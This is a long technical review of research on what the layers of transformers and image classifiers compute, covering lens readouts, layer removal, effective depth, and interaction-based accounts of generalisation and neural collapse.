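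Belrose and colleagues measured the logit lens's bias by comparing its average prediction over many texts with the model's own average prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages diverged by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much less bias, and its predictions were better in every model they tested.

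The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output rather than correct answers, so training does not reward it for learning facts the model does not use. Belrose and colleagues also found that the directions with the most influence on the lens tended to have a large influence on the model's output. But the tuned lens can reproduce some of the later layers' computation. If the last ten layers only applied a linear map, the lens could learn that map and show the answer ten layers early. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, chose the logit lens instead because they wanted to know how close the stream was to a state that the output step could read directly, not what it would become after further processing.

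### Frequent words first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four models with up to 8 billion parameters as they continued passages from Wikipedia. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens for more than 75% of passages, compared with about 33% at the final layer. Almost 80% of these first-layer predictions had changed by the final layer. When the first layer's top token was outside the thousand most frequent, the final prediction almost always differed from it.

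Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". Early layers have little information about the context, so they base their guesses on word frequencies. Later layers replace these guesses with tokens that fit the text.

But the top token is a crude summary of what a layer contains. If a layer gives "the" a probability of 8% and spreads the other 92% over thousands of suitable nouns, "the" comes first even though the layer has narrowed down the topic. Gupta and colleagues checked whether the lens itself caused the preference for frequent tokens. They trained new lenses that learned from the most frequent token a thousand times less often, and that token still dominated the early layers. This makes a simple training bias unlikely, but the word "guess" still implies more of a decision than the readout shows.

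They also argue that models use more layers for harder predictions. Determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. This is weak evidence, because a layer that ranks "the" first in every passage will be right whenever "the" is the answer, even if it makes no use of the context.

Their results on facts avoid this problem. For three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, the second around layer 20, and the third around layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, the model needs little further processing to predict "City".

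On multiple-choice questions, the valid options rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the model chose between them later. To test this without the lens, Gupta and colleagues copied a vector from a question about sentiment into a general-knowledge question with the options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the vector at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one. The switch happened at about the depth the lens had indicated. The experiment shows where the network fixes the type of answer, but not how it chooses between the options.

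### When a fact reaches the last token

Neither lens can read information that the output step does not express as words. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) instead used averages of the model's own vectors. Rana put 2,256 factual questions to four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The 62 possible answers were countries, cities, languages and sports. For each layer, Rana averaged the last-token vectors of all the questions that a model answered the same way, such as with "Argentina", and called this average the answer's centroid. Rana then tested whether a new question's vector lay closest to the centroid of the answer the model went on to give.

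In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions that passed this test jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, and later reached 94%. The other models had similar jumps, and the jump came between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. Late in the network, the test worked just as well after Rana removed every direction that the output step uses for the answers' names. The vectors must therefore contain information about the answer that a readout through those names would miss.

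Rana then tested whether the models use this information. For each question a model got wrong, Rana took the vector at one layer, subtracted the wrong answer's centroid and added the right answer's. At 90% of the network's depth, this corrected between 83% and 97% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. Random changes of the same size corrected 2% to 4%. Subtracting and adding centroids before the jump corrected at most 1%.

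Changes at earlier layers were also smaller, because the centroids are closer together there, but their size does not explain why they failed. In Llama-3.2-1B, a change at the jump equal to 17% of the vector's typical length corrected 36% of wrong answers, while a change of 44% at earlier layers corrected no more than 4%.

These results show the layer at which the answer appears at the last token, but the model may have retrieved it earlier. It could find the fact while processing a person's name, then copy it to the last token through attention some layers later. Rana suggests that this copying may overwrite any earlier change, but did not test this.

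The answer may also arrive less suddenly than the jump suggests. A second measure, how tightly questions cluster around their centroids, kept rising for about ten more layers. The jump was only 7 to 19 percentage points for sports, the only answers that are not names, compared with 41 to 52 for the other kinds of answer.

### Removing and swapping layers

If an answer is readable halfway through a network, the model might not need some of the later layers. Two studies from 2024 tested this on models that are now old.

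In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy without retraining. Removing the first layer, however, ruined the predictions. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that the order of some operations hardly matters.

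From these and other experiments, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models work in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Combines neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features from the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
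| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate tokens | More neurons raise the scores of particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unsuitable candidates | Neurons that lower token scores outnumber those that raise them |

They called the evidence tentative and the boundaries fuzzy, and noted that more than one stage can happen at once. The evidence from attention is particularly open to interpretation because, as Csordás and colleagues point out, a layer that attends less to the last five tokens may be gathering information from earlier tokens.

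Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of layers. They measured the angle between the stream's vectors before and after every possible block of n layers, and removed the block that changed the direction least. This was usually a late block, though not one that included the final layer. They then "healed" the model with a little further training.

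Removing up to about 20% of the layers in Qwen models, 25% in Phi-2, 35% in Mistral 7B and 45% to 55% in Llama-2 models barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing more made accuracy fall abruptly to the level of random guessing. But removing any layers lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short description.

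Gromov and colleagues suggest that the early layers store knowledge and the deeper ones carry out higher-level computation such as mathematical reasoning. Simpler explanations could also account for the difference between the tests. An MMLU answer is a single letter, while a GSM8K solution usually runs to many tokens, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If damage to the model made each token go wrong 1% of the time, a solution of 100 tokens would be free of errors only 37% of the time. HellaSwag is usually scored by comparing the probabilities of whole endings, so the result may depend on small adjustments to those probabilities that would not change the choice of a letter on MMLU.

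The healed models' loss on ordinary text also rose steadily as more layers were removed, even while their MMLU scores stayed flat, so the removed layers had been contributing something. Because healing changes the remaining layers, the results after healing show what a shortened model can learn to do, not what the original model used its late layers for.

### Inside Llama 3.1 70B

In 2025, Csordás and colleagues examined the late layers of intact models more closely. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and most of their results come from just 10 GSM8K problems.

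They first measured each layer's relative contribution, which is the length of the vector the layer adds to the stream divided by the length of the stream before the addition. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network. It dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

Each layer's relative contribution should decline somewhat with depth, because the stream grows as layers add to it. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it, the stream would have length 2 after 4 layers and length 8 after 64. The fifth layer's relative contribution would be 50% and the 65th layer's 12.5%. But this decline would be smooth, so it does not explain a sudden drop halfway through the network. Even a small contribution can matter when two tokens have almost equal scores, because a tiny addition in the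 right direction decides between them.

The direction of the additions changed at the same depth. The first layer's addition was almost at right angles to the stream, and the next few layers mostly strengthened what was there. In the rest of the first half, the additions mostly pointed against the stream, which suggests that these layers were erasing content. From the middle onwards, the layers strengthened existing content again.

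To find out which layers depend on each other, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time:

1. Run a text through the model and record what each layer adds.
2. Run it again, but let the stream pass one layer unchanged.
3. For each later layer, divide the change in what it adds by the length of what it added originally.
4. Keep the largest value over all tokens and problems.

They chose the largest value rather than the average because some late layers might matter only occasionally. In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a certain token and measured the effects on later tokens.

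| Skipped layer | Effect on what later layers add | Effect on the model's predictions | Effect on later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first half | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| In the second half | Weak | Similarly strong | Very weak, apart from a few layers near the top |

The late layers therefore matter for the token the model is about to produce, but they work mostly independently of each other and have little effect on later tokens. Results from the logit lens support this, because its predictions began to approach the final ones at about the depth where that effect faded. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network refines the probabilities for the next token instead of computing intermediate results that the model can reuse.

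Part of the decline in the last column follows from the transformer's design. A layer can influence later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, so the final layer cannot influence them at all, and layers near the end can do so through only a few layers. But layer 45 of 80 still has 35 layers above it, so the design does not explain why the decline begins in the middle.

Skipping one layer at a time can also lead us to underestimate what late layers do together. If two layers do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both could have a large effect.

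Most of the other Llama and Qwen models they tested gave similar results, but Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its early layers hardly built on one another's results from earlier tokens, and it began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64, rather than in the first half like the others. As in the other models, its late layers had little effect on later predictions.

In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues tested whether deep models compute anything that shallow ones do not. They trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers) to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers). Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seems to spread a similar computation over more steps. However, they compared only one pair of models, and even the best-matching layers may not match completely. Any new computation in the larger model would be in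 the part that the maps failed to predict.

### Do harder questions use more layers?

A question such as "What is the capital of the country where this author was born?" takes two steps, or hops. If a model performs the hops in order within one pass through its layers, the second must happen in a later layer than the first. Questions with more hops should then use more depth.

Csordás and colleagues tested this with 20 examples for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions, and for each difficulty level in MATH, a set of competition problems. For every example they computed a depth score:

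depth score = Σ (l · e_l) / Σ e_l

Here l is the layer number, and e_l is how much skipping that layer affects later tokens. The score did not rise with the number of hops or with difficulty. In individual arithmetic problems, the tokens for all the steps stopped mattering at about the same depth. A model computing step by step should instead use the later steps in later layers.

The depth score is an average position, though, so it can miss a change in the range of layers a model uses. If layers 35 to 45 matter equally for an easy question and layers 20 to 60 matter equally for a hard one, the score is 40 for both.

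Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached a similar conclusion with other measures. They tested Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, a set of problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They defined "effective depth" as the layer where a model turns from computing new content to refining its prediction, and estimated it in three ways. The results for Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, were:

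| Definition of effective depth | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions change from erasing to strengthening | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Logit lens's divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| Logit lens's top five tokens overlap the final five by more than 30% | 61 | 59 | 60 |

Effective depth hardly changed with difficulty, and it was a roughly constant share of the network across model sizes. It was also no greater in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. Such models probably benefit from the text they write, because each new token gives them another pass through all the layers and lets them use their earlier results.

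But the three definitions give different estimates of how much of the network is in use. The first puts the transition about two-thirds of the way through, and the other two put it more than 85% of the way through. These later figures don't suggest that the second half is idle, though the logit lens may simply fail to read the answer until late. The measures can also be erratic. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the second definition gave layer 20 on HellaSwag, 24 on AIME24 and 1 on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are somewhat unstable.

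Curth and colleagues argue that such tests define difficulty too loosely and average over too many tokens. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on short family stories. Each sentence in a story states one relation, such as "Michael has a son called John", except the last, which asks how two of the people are related. They used 100 stories for each number of hops from 2 to 10, and every answer was a single token, such as "aunt".

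Most of the smaller models showed no difference between easy and hard stories. In four of the largest, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, correct answers to short stories appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier than correct answers to long ones. This is some evidence that these models use depth adaptively, but stories with more hops also contain more text, which might contribute to the delay.

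Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story and then restored the original vector at a single token and layer, to see which tokens held the information at that layer. In longer stories, information about the relation generally moved to other tokens earlier. It also reached the last token earlier in one set of stories, but not in a set with more varied relations.

The effect was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models trained on the task. With longer chains, these models began combining information earlier and finished later, a change that an average position can hide. When training adjusted every weight, the models also found the answers to harder stories in later layers. They did worse on stories longer than those in training, perhaps because they had no spare layers left. When training adjusted only the attention weights, and only slightly, the models coped with the longer stories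 but found easy and hard answers at similar depths.

The final layers did not always improve the answer. In almost all the pretrained models, the total probability of family words dipped near the end, and the remaining probability became more spread out. Curth and colleagues suggest that this may make the model's confidence more accurate. In the middle layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, the logit lens gave the right answer for up to half of the 10-hop stories, but the final output was right for only 10%. The model's final prediction was often a blank line to fill in, possibly because the prompts lacked the format it was trained on.

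### Proteins, tables and loops

Work on other kinds of transformer has helped separate the effects of language from those of the architecture. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the layer-skipping experiment on 26 protein models from seven families. These models learn from amino acid sequences, and many fill in hidden parts of a sequence instead of predicting the next token.

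In most model families, skipping a late layer had little effect on other positions, and the contrast with earlier layers grew with model size. Models can therefore show this pattern without being trained to predict the next word. ESM3 and ProGen3 were partial exceptions. In ESM3, which also learns from protein structure, the layers with the weakest effects were mainly early ones. In ProGen3, which uses only some of its weights for each token, the contrast did not grow with size.

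In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied six transformers that make predictions from tables of data. They trained a separate output step for each layer and found that early layers could already produce good predictions, although not through the original output step. They then trained a model that applied a single layer repeatedly. It had 20% of the parameters of a comparable model with six different layers and performed about as well.

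This suggests that different layers can do much the same work, but not that one step is enough, because a model that runs one layer six times still takes six steps. Whether a model needs different weights in each layer is a separate question from whether it needs every step of computation. Experiments that delete a layer remove its weights and a step of computation together, so they don't separate the two questions.

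Some language models also use the same layers repeatedly. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined four of them and found that each loop often went through stages like those of an entire ordinary model. In three of the four, each layer's output soon settled to nearly the same vector on every loop, so further loops added almost nothing. In the fourth, Ouro, the outputs kept drifting. Huginn was one of the three that settled, but its attention pattern did not resemble that of any ordinary model the researchers knew of. So the stages that Lad and colleagues described are common, but a transformer can work without them.

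### Why deeper models might still do better

Deeper models get better results, which is odd if late layers add so little. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 language models on a public leaderboard and found that depth predicted performance even after they accounted for layer width. They did not account for the amount or quality of training data, so the comparison cannot show that the extra layers caused the improvement. Even if the extra layers do help, they could do so by letting the model refine its predictions in smaller steps, without any new kind of computation.

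Another objection comes from circuits, groups of components in different layers that carry out a task together. A well-known example is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text and needs at least two layers to do so. Researchers have also traced how a model adds numbers over several layers. Csordás and colleagues accept these findings, and their own measurements show pairs of layers, sometimes far apart, that build directly on each other. They reply that the known circuits combine simple operations into one larger one. They know of no case where a model sometimes outputs a complex mechanism's result directly and sometimes passes it to another complex mechanism.

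That reply sets a demanding standard, and a circuit of several steps could fit within the first half of an 80-layer network anyway. Known circuits therefore show that models compute in steps, but they don't show that those steps require the late layers.

There is fairly good evidence that late layers in most of these models do little for later tokens and mainly adjust the next prediction. The evidence that they add no knowledge is weaker. Under the definition of knowledge as effects on the output, a layer that changes which token ranks first has added knowledge, even if no later token uses it.

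It is also unclear whether training or architecture is responsible. Sun and colleagues, who named the problem the "curse of depth" in 2025, blame the normalisation step at the start of each layer. Their remedy, described in a revised version of *Mix-LN* (2024), scales down the step's output more in deeper layers.

Csordás and colleagues found signs that the training task matters too. They trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, and these models used later layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when the models had to predict only the answers and not the questions, which are largely unpredictable. They judged this by eye from four examples. But fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problem made little difference to how it processed individual examples.

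## Complex interactions and generalisation to unseen data

Cheng and colleagues found that the late layers of ResNet-20 mainly drop complex interactions, and argued that these layers therefore remove patterns that would not carry over to new data. Their argument depends on a claim developed over several papers by Quanshi Zhang's group in Shanghai that interactions among few input parts generalise better than interactions among many. The claim is necessary because a layer can gain or lose knowledge without making the network any better on new inputs.

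### From interactions to the whole network

By the matching theorem, a network's score on any input equals the sum of its interaction effects. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) infer in *Technical Report* that a network generalises as well as its interactions do. In their example, red features and a long beak jointly raise a bird classifier's score for "flamingo". If this interaction also appears in unseen photographs and raises the same score, it helps the network classify them. A network whose interactions mostly behave like this should have high test accuracy.

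The theorem supports this argument less than it seems to, because it holds for any function, including one that fails on every new input. A network can also be right on a new input without reusing interactions from training. Suppose it has learned to tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. A new sequence can produce interactions among positions that never all contained ones in the same training sequence, and the network will still answer correctly.

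The claim about complexity is narrower and easier to test. The group has tested it in three ways.

### Overlap between networks and between datasets

Cheng and colleagues count an interaction as generalisable if two networks trained for the same task both have it. They list each network's salient interactions of one order for one input, at a fairly late layer such as the sixth of ResNet-20's nine blocks. They divide the number of interactions on both lists by the number on at least one. If the networks have 10 and 8 salient pairs, with 6 in common, the overlap is 6/12, or 50%. In four image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and three language models fine-tuned on SST-2, the overlap was usually higher for low-order interactions.

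This measure compares networks rather than data, so if two networks trained on the same photographs both learn a spurious pattern, such as using grass to recognise dogs, the measure will count that pattern as generalisable.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, compare training data with test data instead. For one class and one order, they average each interaction's effect over the training examples and again over the test examples. The similarity of the two lists of averages is

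Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

where a and b hold the averages, with positive and negative effects in separate entries. Suppose three interactions average 1.0, 0.5 and −0.2 in training and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in testing. The one that changes sign adds nothing to the top of the fraction and 0.4 to the bottom, so the similarity is 1.3/1.9, or 0.68. In two networks for tabular data and three for handwritten digits, low orders usually had the higher similarity. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of low-layer parameters, found the same trend in three more image classifiers and a small BERT model.

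Zhou and colleagues' test uses unseen data, but measurement noise could also produce the decline, because each average comes from a limited number of examples and complex effects are noisier. Averages consisting only of noise would have a similarity of about 0.17. The similarity between two halves of the training set would be a useful baseline. If it fell just as fast with order, the decline would not be evidence about generalisation.

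He and colleagues train a second network on the test set, which was not used to train the original network. They count an interaction in the original network as generalisable if it also has a salient effect of the same sign in the second network, given the same input. This avoids searching many test examples for every interaction. But training and test sets usually come from the same source, so an interaction involving the grass would still count as generalisable.

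Test sets are also often smaller than training sets. CIFAR-10, for example, has a fifth as many test images. A network trained on the smaller set may miss complex patterns that are real, and the method would then wrongly count them as failing to generalise.

### Chance overlap and the cutoff

Two networks with nothing in common would still overlap more on simple interactions, because there are fewer to choose from. Suppose an input has 12 parts and each network picks 10 interactions of a given order at random:

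| | Pairs | Sets of six |
|---|---|---|
| Possible sets | 66 | 924 |
| Expected number in common | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Approximate overlap | 8% | 0.5% |

Cheng and colleagues address this by comparing order m with order n − m, because both have the same number of possible sets. With 12 parts, for example, there are 66 pairs and 66 sets of ten. They report that low orders still generalise better across networks.

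The comparison makes the number of possible sets equal, but not the number that pass the salience cutoff. Simple interactions pass more often because they are stronger. If 20 of the 66 pairs and 2 of the 66 sets of ten passed at random in each network, the expected overlap would be about 18% for pairs and 1.5% for sets of ten.

In their layerwise results, Cheng and colleagues found almost no interactions of the four highest orders, which with 12 parts are orders 9 to 12. These include the partners of orders 1, 2 and 3, so the comparison is informative mainly for order 4 against 8 and order 5 against 7, and provides little evidence about the simplest interactions.

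The cutoff also lowers the measured overlap for weak interactions that both networks share. If small differences between networks mean that weak interactions pass the cutoff only half the time in each, their expected overlap is 33%. For interactions that pass 90% of the time, it is 82%. Comparing simple and complex interactions of equal strength would remove the advantage that the cutoff gives to stronger interactions.

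### Stability under small noise

Cheng and colleagues also tested how stable each interaction is. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the training inputs, then divided the average size of each salient effect by its standard deviation. This ratio fell as the order of the interaction rose. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that complex interactions were more likely than simple ones to change sign under adversarial perturbations, which are small changes designed to mislead a network.

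A complex interaction involves more parts of the input and therefore more noise, but Cheng and colleagues argue that it also involves more signal. In CIFAR-10 images, the typical ratio of noise to signal was about the same for every order. This accounts for noise in the pixels, but not for how the calculation amplifies errors in the scores. If those errors were independent, an effect's standard deviation would be eight times as large at order 7 as at order 1. The real increase should be smaller, because noise in one image shifts many of its masked scores together and partly cancels in the calculation. Some of the instability may still come from the calculation rather than the network.

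Zhou and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the instability. In the simplest case, they treat an AND interaction as a product with one factor per part. If each factor has a mean of 1 and a variance of s², the product's variance is

(1 + s²)^k − 1

They describe the growth with order as roughly exponential, and report roughly exponential growth in trained networks. But when the noise is small, the formula is almost linear in the order. With s² = 0.01, the variance is 0.010 at order 1, 0.051 at order 5 and 0.105 at order 10. Something else must explain a much steeper rise, and the amplification of errors in the scores is an obvious candidate.

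### Two or three phases of training

*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang and Lin, 2024) reported that networks learn interactions in two phases. Before training, most of the interaction strength is at medium orders. In the first phase, these interactions shrink and simple ones grow. In the second phase, the network learns interactions of gradually increasing order. The gap between training and test loss starts to widen at about the start of the second phase.

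Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, found the pattern in image classifiers, BERT models and a network for three-dimensional shapes, and gave a mathematical proof for a simplified model of training. The model is a regression that tries to recover the interactions of the finished network. Noise blurs the signal that an interaction is present, with a variance of 2^k·σ² at order k, and training corresponds to a gradual fall in σ². If the finished network had only one interaction, the regression would give it 1/(1 + 4^k·σ²) of its final strength:

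| Noise σ² | Order 1 | Order 3 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 61% | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 99% | 91% |

Simple interactions therefore approach their final strength first. The model's predictions match the measured distributions well, though Ren, Zhang and colleagues choose the best-fitting σ² at each stage of training.

The proof relies heavily on the assumptions that training behaves like steadily falling noise and that the variance of this noise doubles with every extra part. It covers the second phase. The explanation of the first phase is informal, and says that the network moves from its random start towards the solution for high noise. The proof also does not show that complex interactions generalise badly, because its target is whatever the finished network has learned, good or bad.

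He and colleagues use their transfer test to divide training into three phases:

1. The network removes interactions left over from its random starting weights and learns a few simple ones that generalise.
2. It learns more complex interactions that generalise less well. The test loss keeps falling but levels off.
3. It learns mostly complex interactions that fail to transfer. The loss gap widens, and the test loss may rise.

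The middle phase matters for the argument because the network still improves on unseen data while it learns more complex interactions. He and colleagues call the non-generalisable interactions the direct cause of the loss gap, but their evidence is that the two change together during training. Removing the interactions to see whether the gap closes would be a better test.

Zhou and colleagues come closer to an experiment on the cause of overfitting. They gave up to 30% of the training examples wrong labels, which a network can fit only by learning something that won't generalise. Networks trained on more wrong labels had stronger complex interactions and learned simple ones more slowly. This is good evidence that overfitting produces complex interactions, but it doesn't show that a complex interaction is usually a sign of overfitting.

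Complex interactions can be slow to learn even when they are correct. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a five-layer network on all 1,024 settings of ten bits, to detect when every bit in a chosen set was on. The network learned small sets directly, but for large sets it first learned a mixture of simpler interactions and later removed them. This may be partly because large sets are rarely all on. Two given bits are both on in 256 of the settings, but nine given bits are all on in only two.

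### A shape for each kind of interaction

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, propose separating generalisable from non-generalisable interactions by how their strength is spread over the orders. The strength of generalisable interactions declines steadily as the order rises, while that of non-generalisable ones forms a spindle shape that peaks at medium orders. The method fits a network's total interaction strength at each order as the sum of a declining curve and a spindle.

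They tested this by adding random noise to the weights of trained networks, or adversarial perturbations to the inputs. The interactions that appeared had the spindle shape, and the fitted spindle grew with the amount of noise while the declining curve changed little. Interactions that networks acquired while overfitting also had the spindle shape.

However, the spindle shape arises largely because there are more medium-sized sets than small or large ones. Ten parts, for example, form 10 sets of one, 252 sets of five and one set of ten, so a disturbance that affects every set about equally has its greatest total strength at medium sizes. The shape is a reasonable sign of noise, but a real task could also require interactions of medium order, and the fit might assign them to the spindle. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have found only a general trend and cannot tell whether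 any particular interaction will generalise.

### Confusing samples and the early layers

Overfitting affects some examples differently from others. When Zhang and colleagues kept training networks after the loss gap had begun to widen, complex interactions with mutually cancelling effects appeared on only some examples, which the researchers call "confusing samples". On the others, the networks continued to rely on simple interactions.

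Many confusing samples are also hard samples, meaning those with the highest loss, but the two groups differ. Some hard samples have few interactions of any kind, so the network has little to base an answer on. The network is still confident on some confusing samples because many simple interactions remain alongside the cancelling ones.

To compare two networks, Zhang and colleagues calculated the average order of the interactions on each test example, weighted by strength. They varied one factor at a time, mainly in ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10:

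| Difference between the two networks | Confusing samples |
|---|---|
| Weights of the first nine layers | Almost entirely different |
| Training images (two separate sets of 1,000) | More similar |
| Starting weights of the later layers | Similar |
| Design after the first nine layers (ResNet-56 or ResNet-32) | Similar |

Sharing only the first layer made the confusing samples similar, even when the two networks learned from different images. In a small BERT model, changing the first transformer block also had more effect than changing the training sentences or the later layers.

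If random differences between networks decide which examples have complex interactions, those interactions probably reflect accidents of training more than patterns in the data. This supports the group's view of overfitting. But the differences were not entirely random, because the early layers in these comparisons came from other networks that had already finished training.

The masking method could also explain part of the result. The researchers masked the intermediate features of image patches rather than the pixels, so two networks with the same early layers can start from identical masked features. This alone could make their interactions more alike. Masking the pixels in both networks would show how much of the similarity remains. The evidence consists of scatter plots, so it is also hard to say how large the differences between the rows of the table are.

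### Evidence from outside the group

All the tests so far come from the Shanghai group and its collaborators. Two outside studies address related questions using other definitions of an interaction.

In *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020) studied dropout, a training method that randomly sets some inputs or units to zero. They defined an interaction among several variables as the part of an output's variation that no smaller group of those variables can explain. They trained networks on 1,500 examples with 25 random inputs and a random target, so anything a network learned was spurious. Without dropout, the networks learned substantial complex interactions. Dropout weakened complex interactions more than simple ones.

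With a dropout rate of one half, a single input survives half the time, but four given inputs all survive only one time in sixteen. However, there are far more possible interactions among four inputs, since 25 inputs can form 12,650 different sets of four. A network therefore has far more ways to fit noise with complex interactions, which is a plausible reason for them to generalise worse on average.

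The same study shows that suppressing complex interactions can be a mistake. Lengerich and colleagues took a collection of documents in 20 classes and added a 21st class, which was the correct label whenever k extra random numbers were all above 0.5. The best dropout rate was 0.375 with one extra number, 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. The best rate was zero on data about bicycle rental demand, which depends on combinations of factors such as the hour and the day of the week.

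In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) examined the order in which transformers learn interactions, which they define as statistical dependencies among tokens in the data. In one experiment, they generated sequences of 20 tokens that depended on each other in groups of four, and trained a simplified three-layer transformer to fill in missing tokens. Its loss on unseen sequences first levelled off at the best value possible with pairs, then at the best value possible with groups of three. It reached its lowest level only after the network had learned the groups of four.

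The layers' weights also changed in sequence, starting with the last layer, then the middle layer, and finally the first. The last layer alone can represent pairs because skip connections bring it the original tokens, but it needs the earlier layers to represent larger groups.

Rende and colleagues then trained a small BERT-like model on Wikipedia text and tested it on artificial versions of the text that preserved interactions only up to a chosen order. The loss on the low-order versions stopped falling after about 60 passes through the training data, while the loss on text with high-order interactions kept falling. Some of the test text came from a trained copy of the model, which may favour the later stages of training. Even so, the result is evidence against treating the late arrival of complex interactions as the start of overfitting.

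The two outside studies support the view that networks tend to learn simple interactions first and can use complex ones to fit noise, but they do not justify using order alone to decide whether an interaction generalises. Order also depends on how a researcher divides the input. A wheel that fits inside one image patch can have an effect of order 1, but with smaller patches the same wheel might need an interaction of order 4. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about a small ball and a large ball, which people find equally easy to recognise although the large one covers many more pixels.

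This leaves the conclusion about ResNet-20's late layers uncertain. Cheng and colleagues inferred that the dropped interactions would not generalise because they were of high order and because of the results of the overlap and stability tests. But those tests measured each order as a whole, not the dropped interactions specifically. A more direct approach would be to apply He and colleagues' transfer test separately to the interactions that the late layers drop and to those of the same order that they keep. If the dropped ones transferred less often, that would be evidence that the late layers select for generalisation and do not merely simplify.

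## Compression in later layers and transfer to different data

The late layers of an image classifier often move examples of the same class closer together. This may not reduce accuracy on new images from the same classes, but it can remove information that would be useful for a different task. For example, if every photograph of a dog ends up at nearly the same point, a linear classifier can no longer separate the breeds. Researchers look for this loss by fitting new probes to each layer on data from other classes, as in the two-bit example, where the question changed to whether x1 was on.

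### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described the extreme case. They trained three types of image classifier on each of seven datasets, and continued long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. In the last layer before the output, four changes happened together:

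1. The examples of each class moved towards the class's average vector, and the variation within the class shrank towards zero.
2. The class averages, measured from their common centre, became equally long and separated by equal angles.
3. The output step's weight vector for each class lined up with that class's average.
4. The network's decision came to match a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest average.

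With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages approaches −1/(C − 1). Three averages form an equilateral triangle and are 120 degrees apart, measured from its center. Ten averages are about 96 degrees apart and span nine dimensions, so a fully collapsed layer in a ten-class network has a numerical rank of 9.

Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on test images and resistance to adversarial perturbations improved as the collapse progressed. But the improvements and the collapse happened during the same long training, so this does not show that one caused the other. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings where stronger collapse went with worse results, both on new images of the same kind and on other tasks. It also distinguishes collapse on training images from collapse on test images, and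 reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not show collapse on test images.

### Separation from layer to layer

Collapse is easiest to see in the last layer, but it builds up gradually. A common way to track it is the ratio

Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B)

where Tr(Σ_W) is the total variance of examples around their class averages and Tr(Σ_B) is the total variance of the class averages themselves. The ratio is low when classes are compact and far apart.

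Hangfeng He and Weijie Su reported in 2023 that a closely related measure falls by roughly the same factor at every layer of a trained classifier. They illustrated this with plain ReLU networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers, trained on pictures of clothing with three optimisers. If each layer reduced the measure by 10%, 16 layers would reduce it by 81%.

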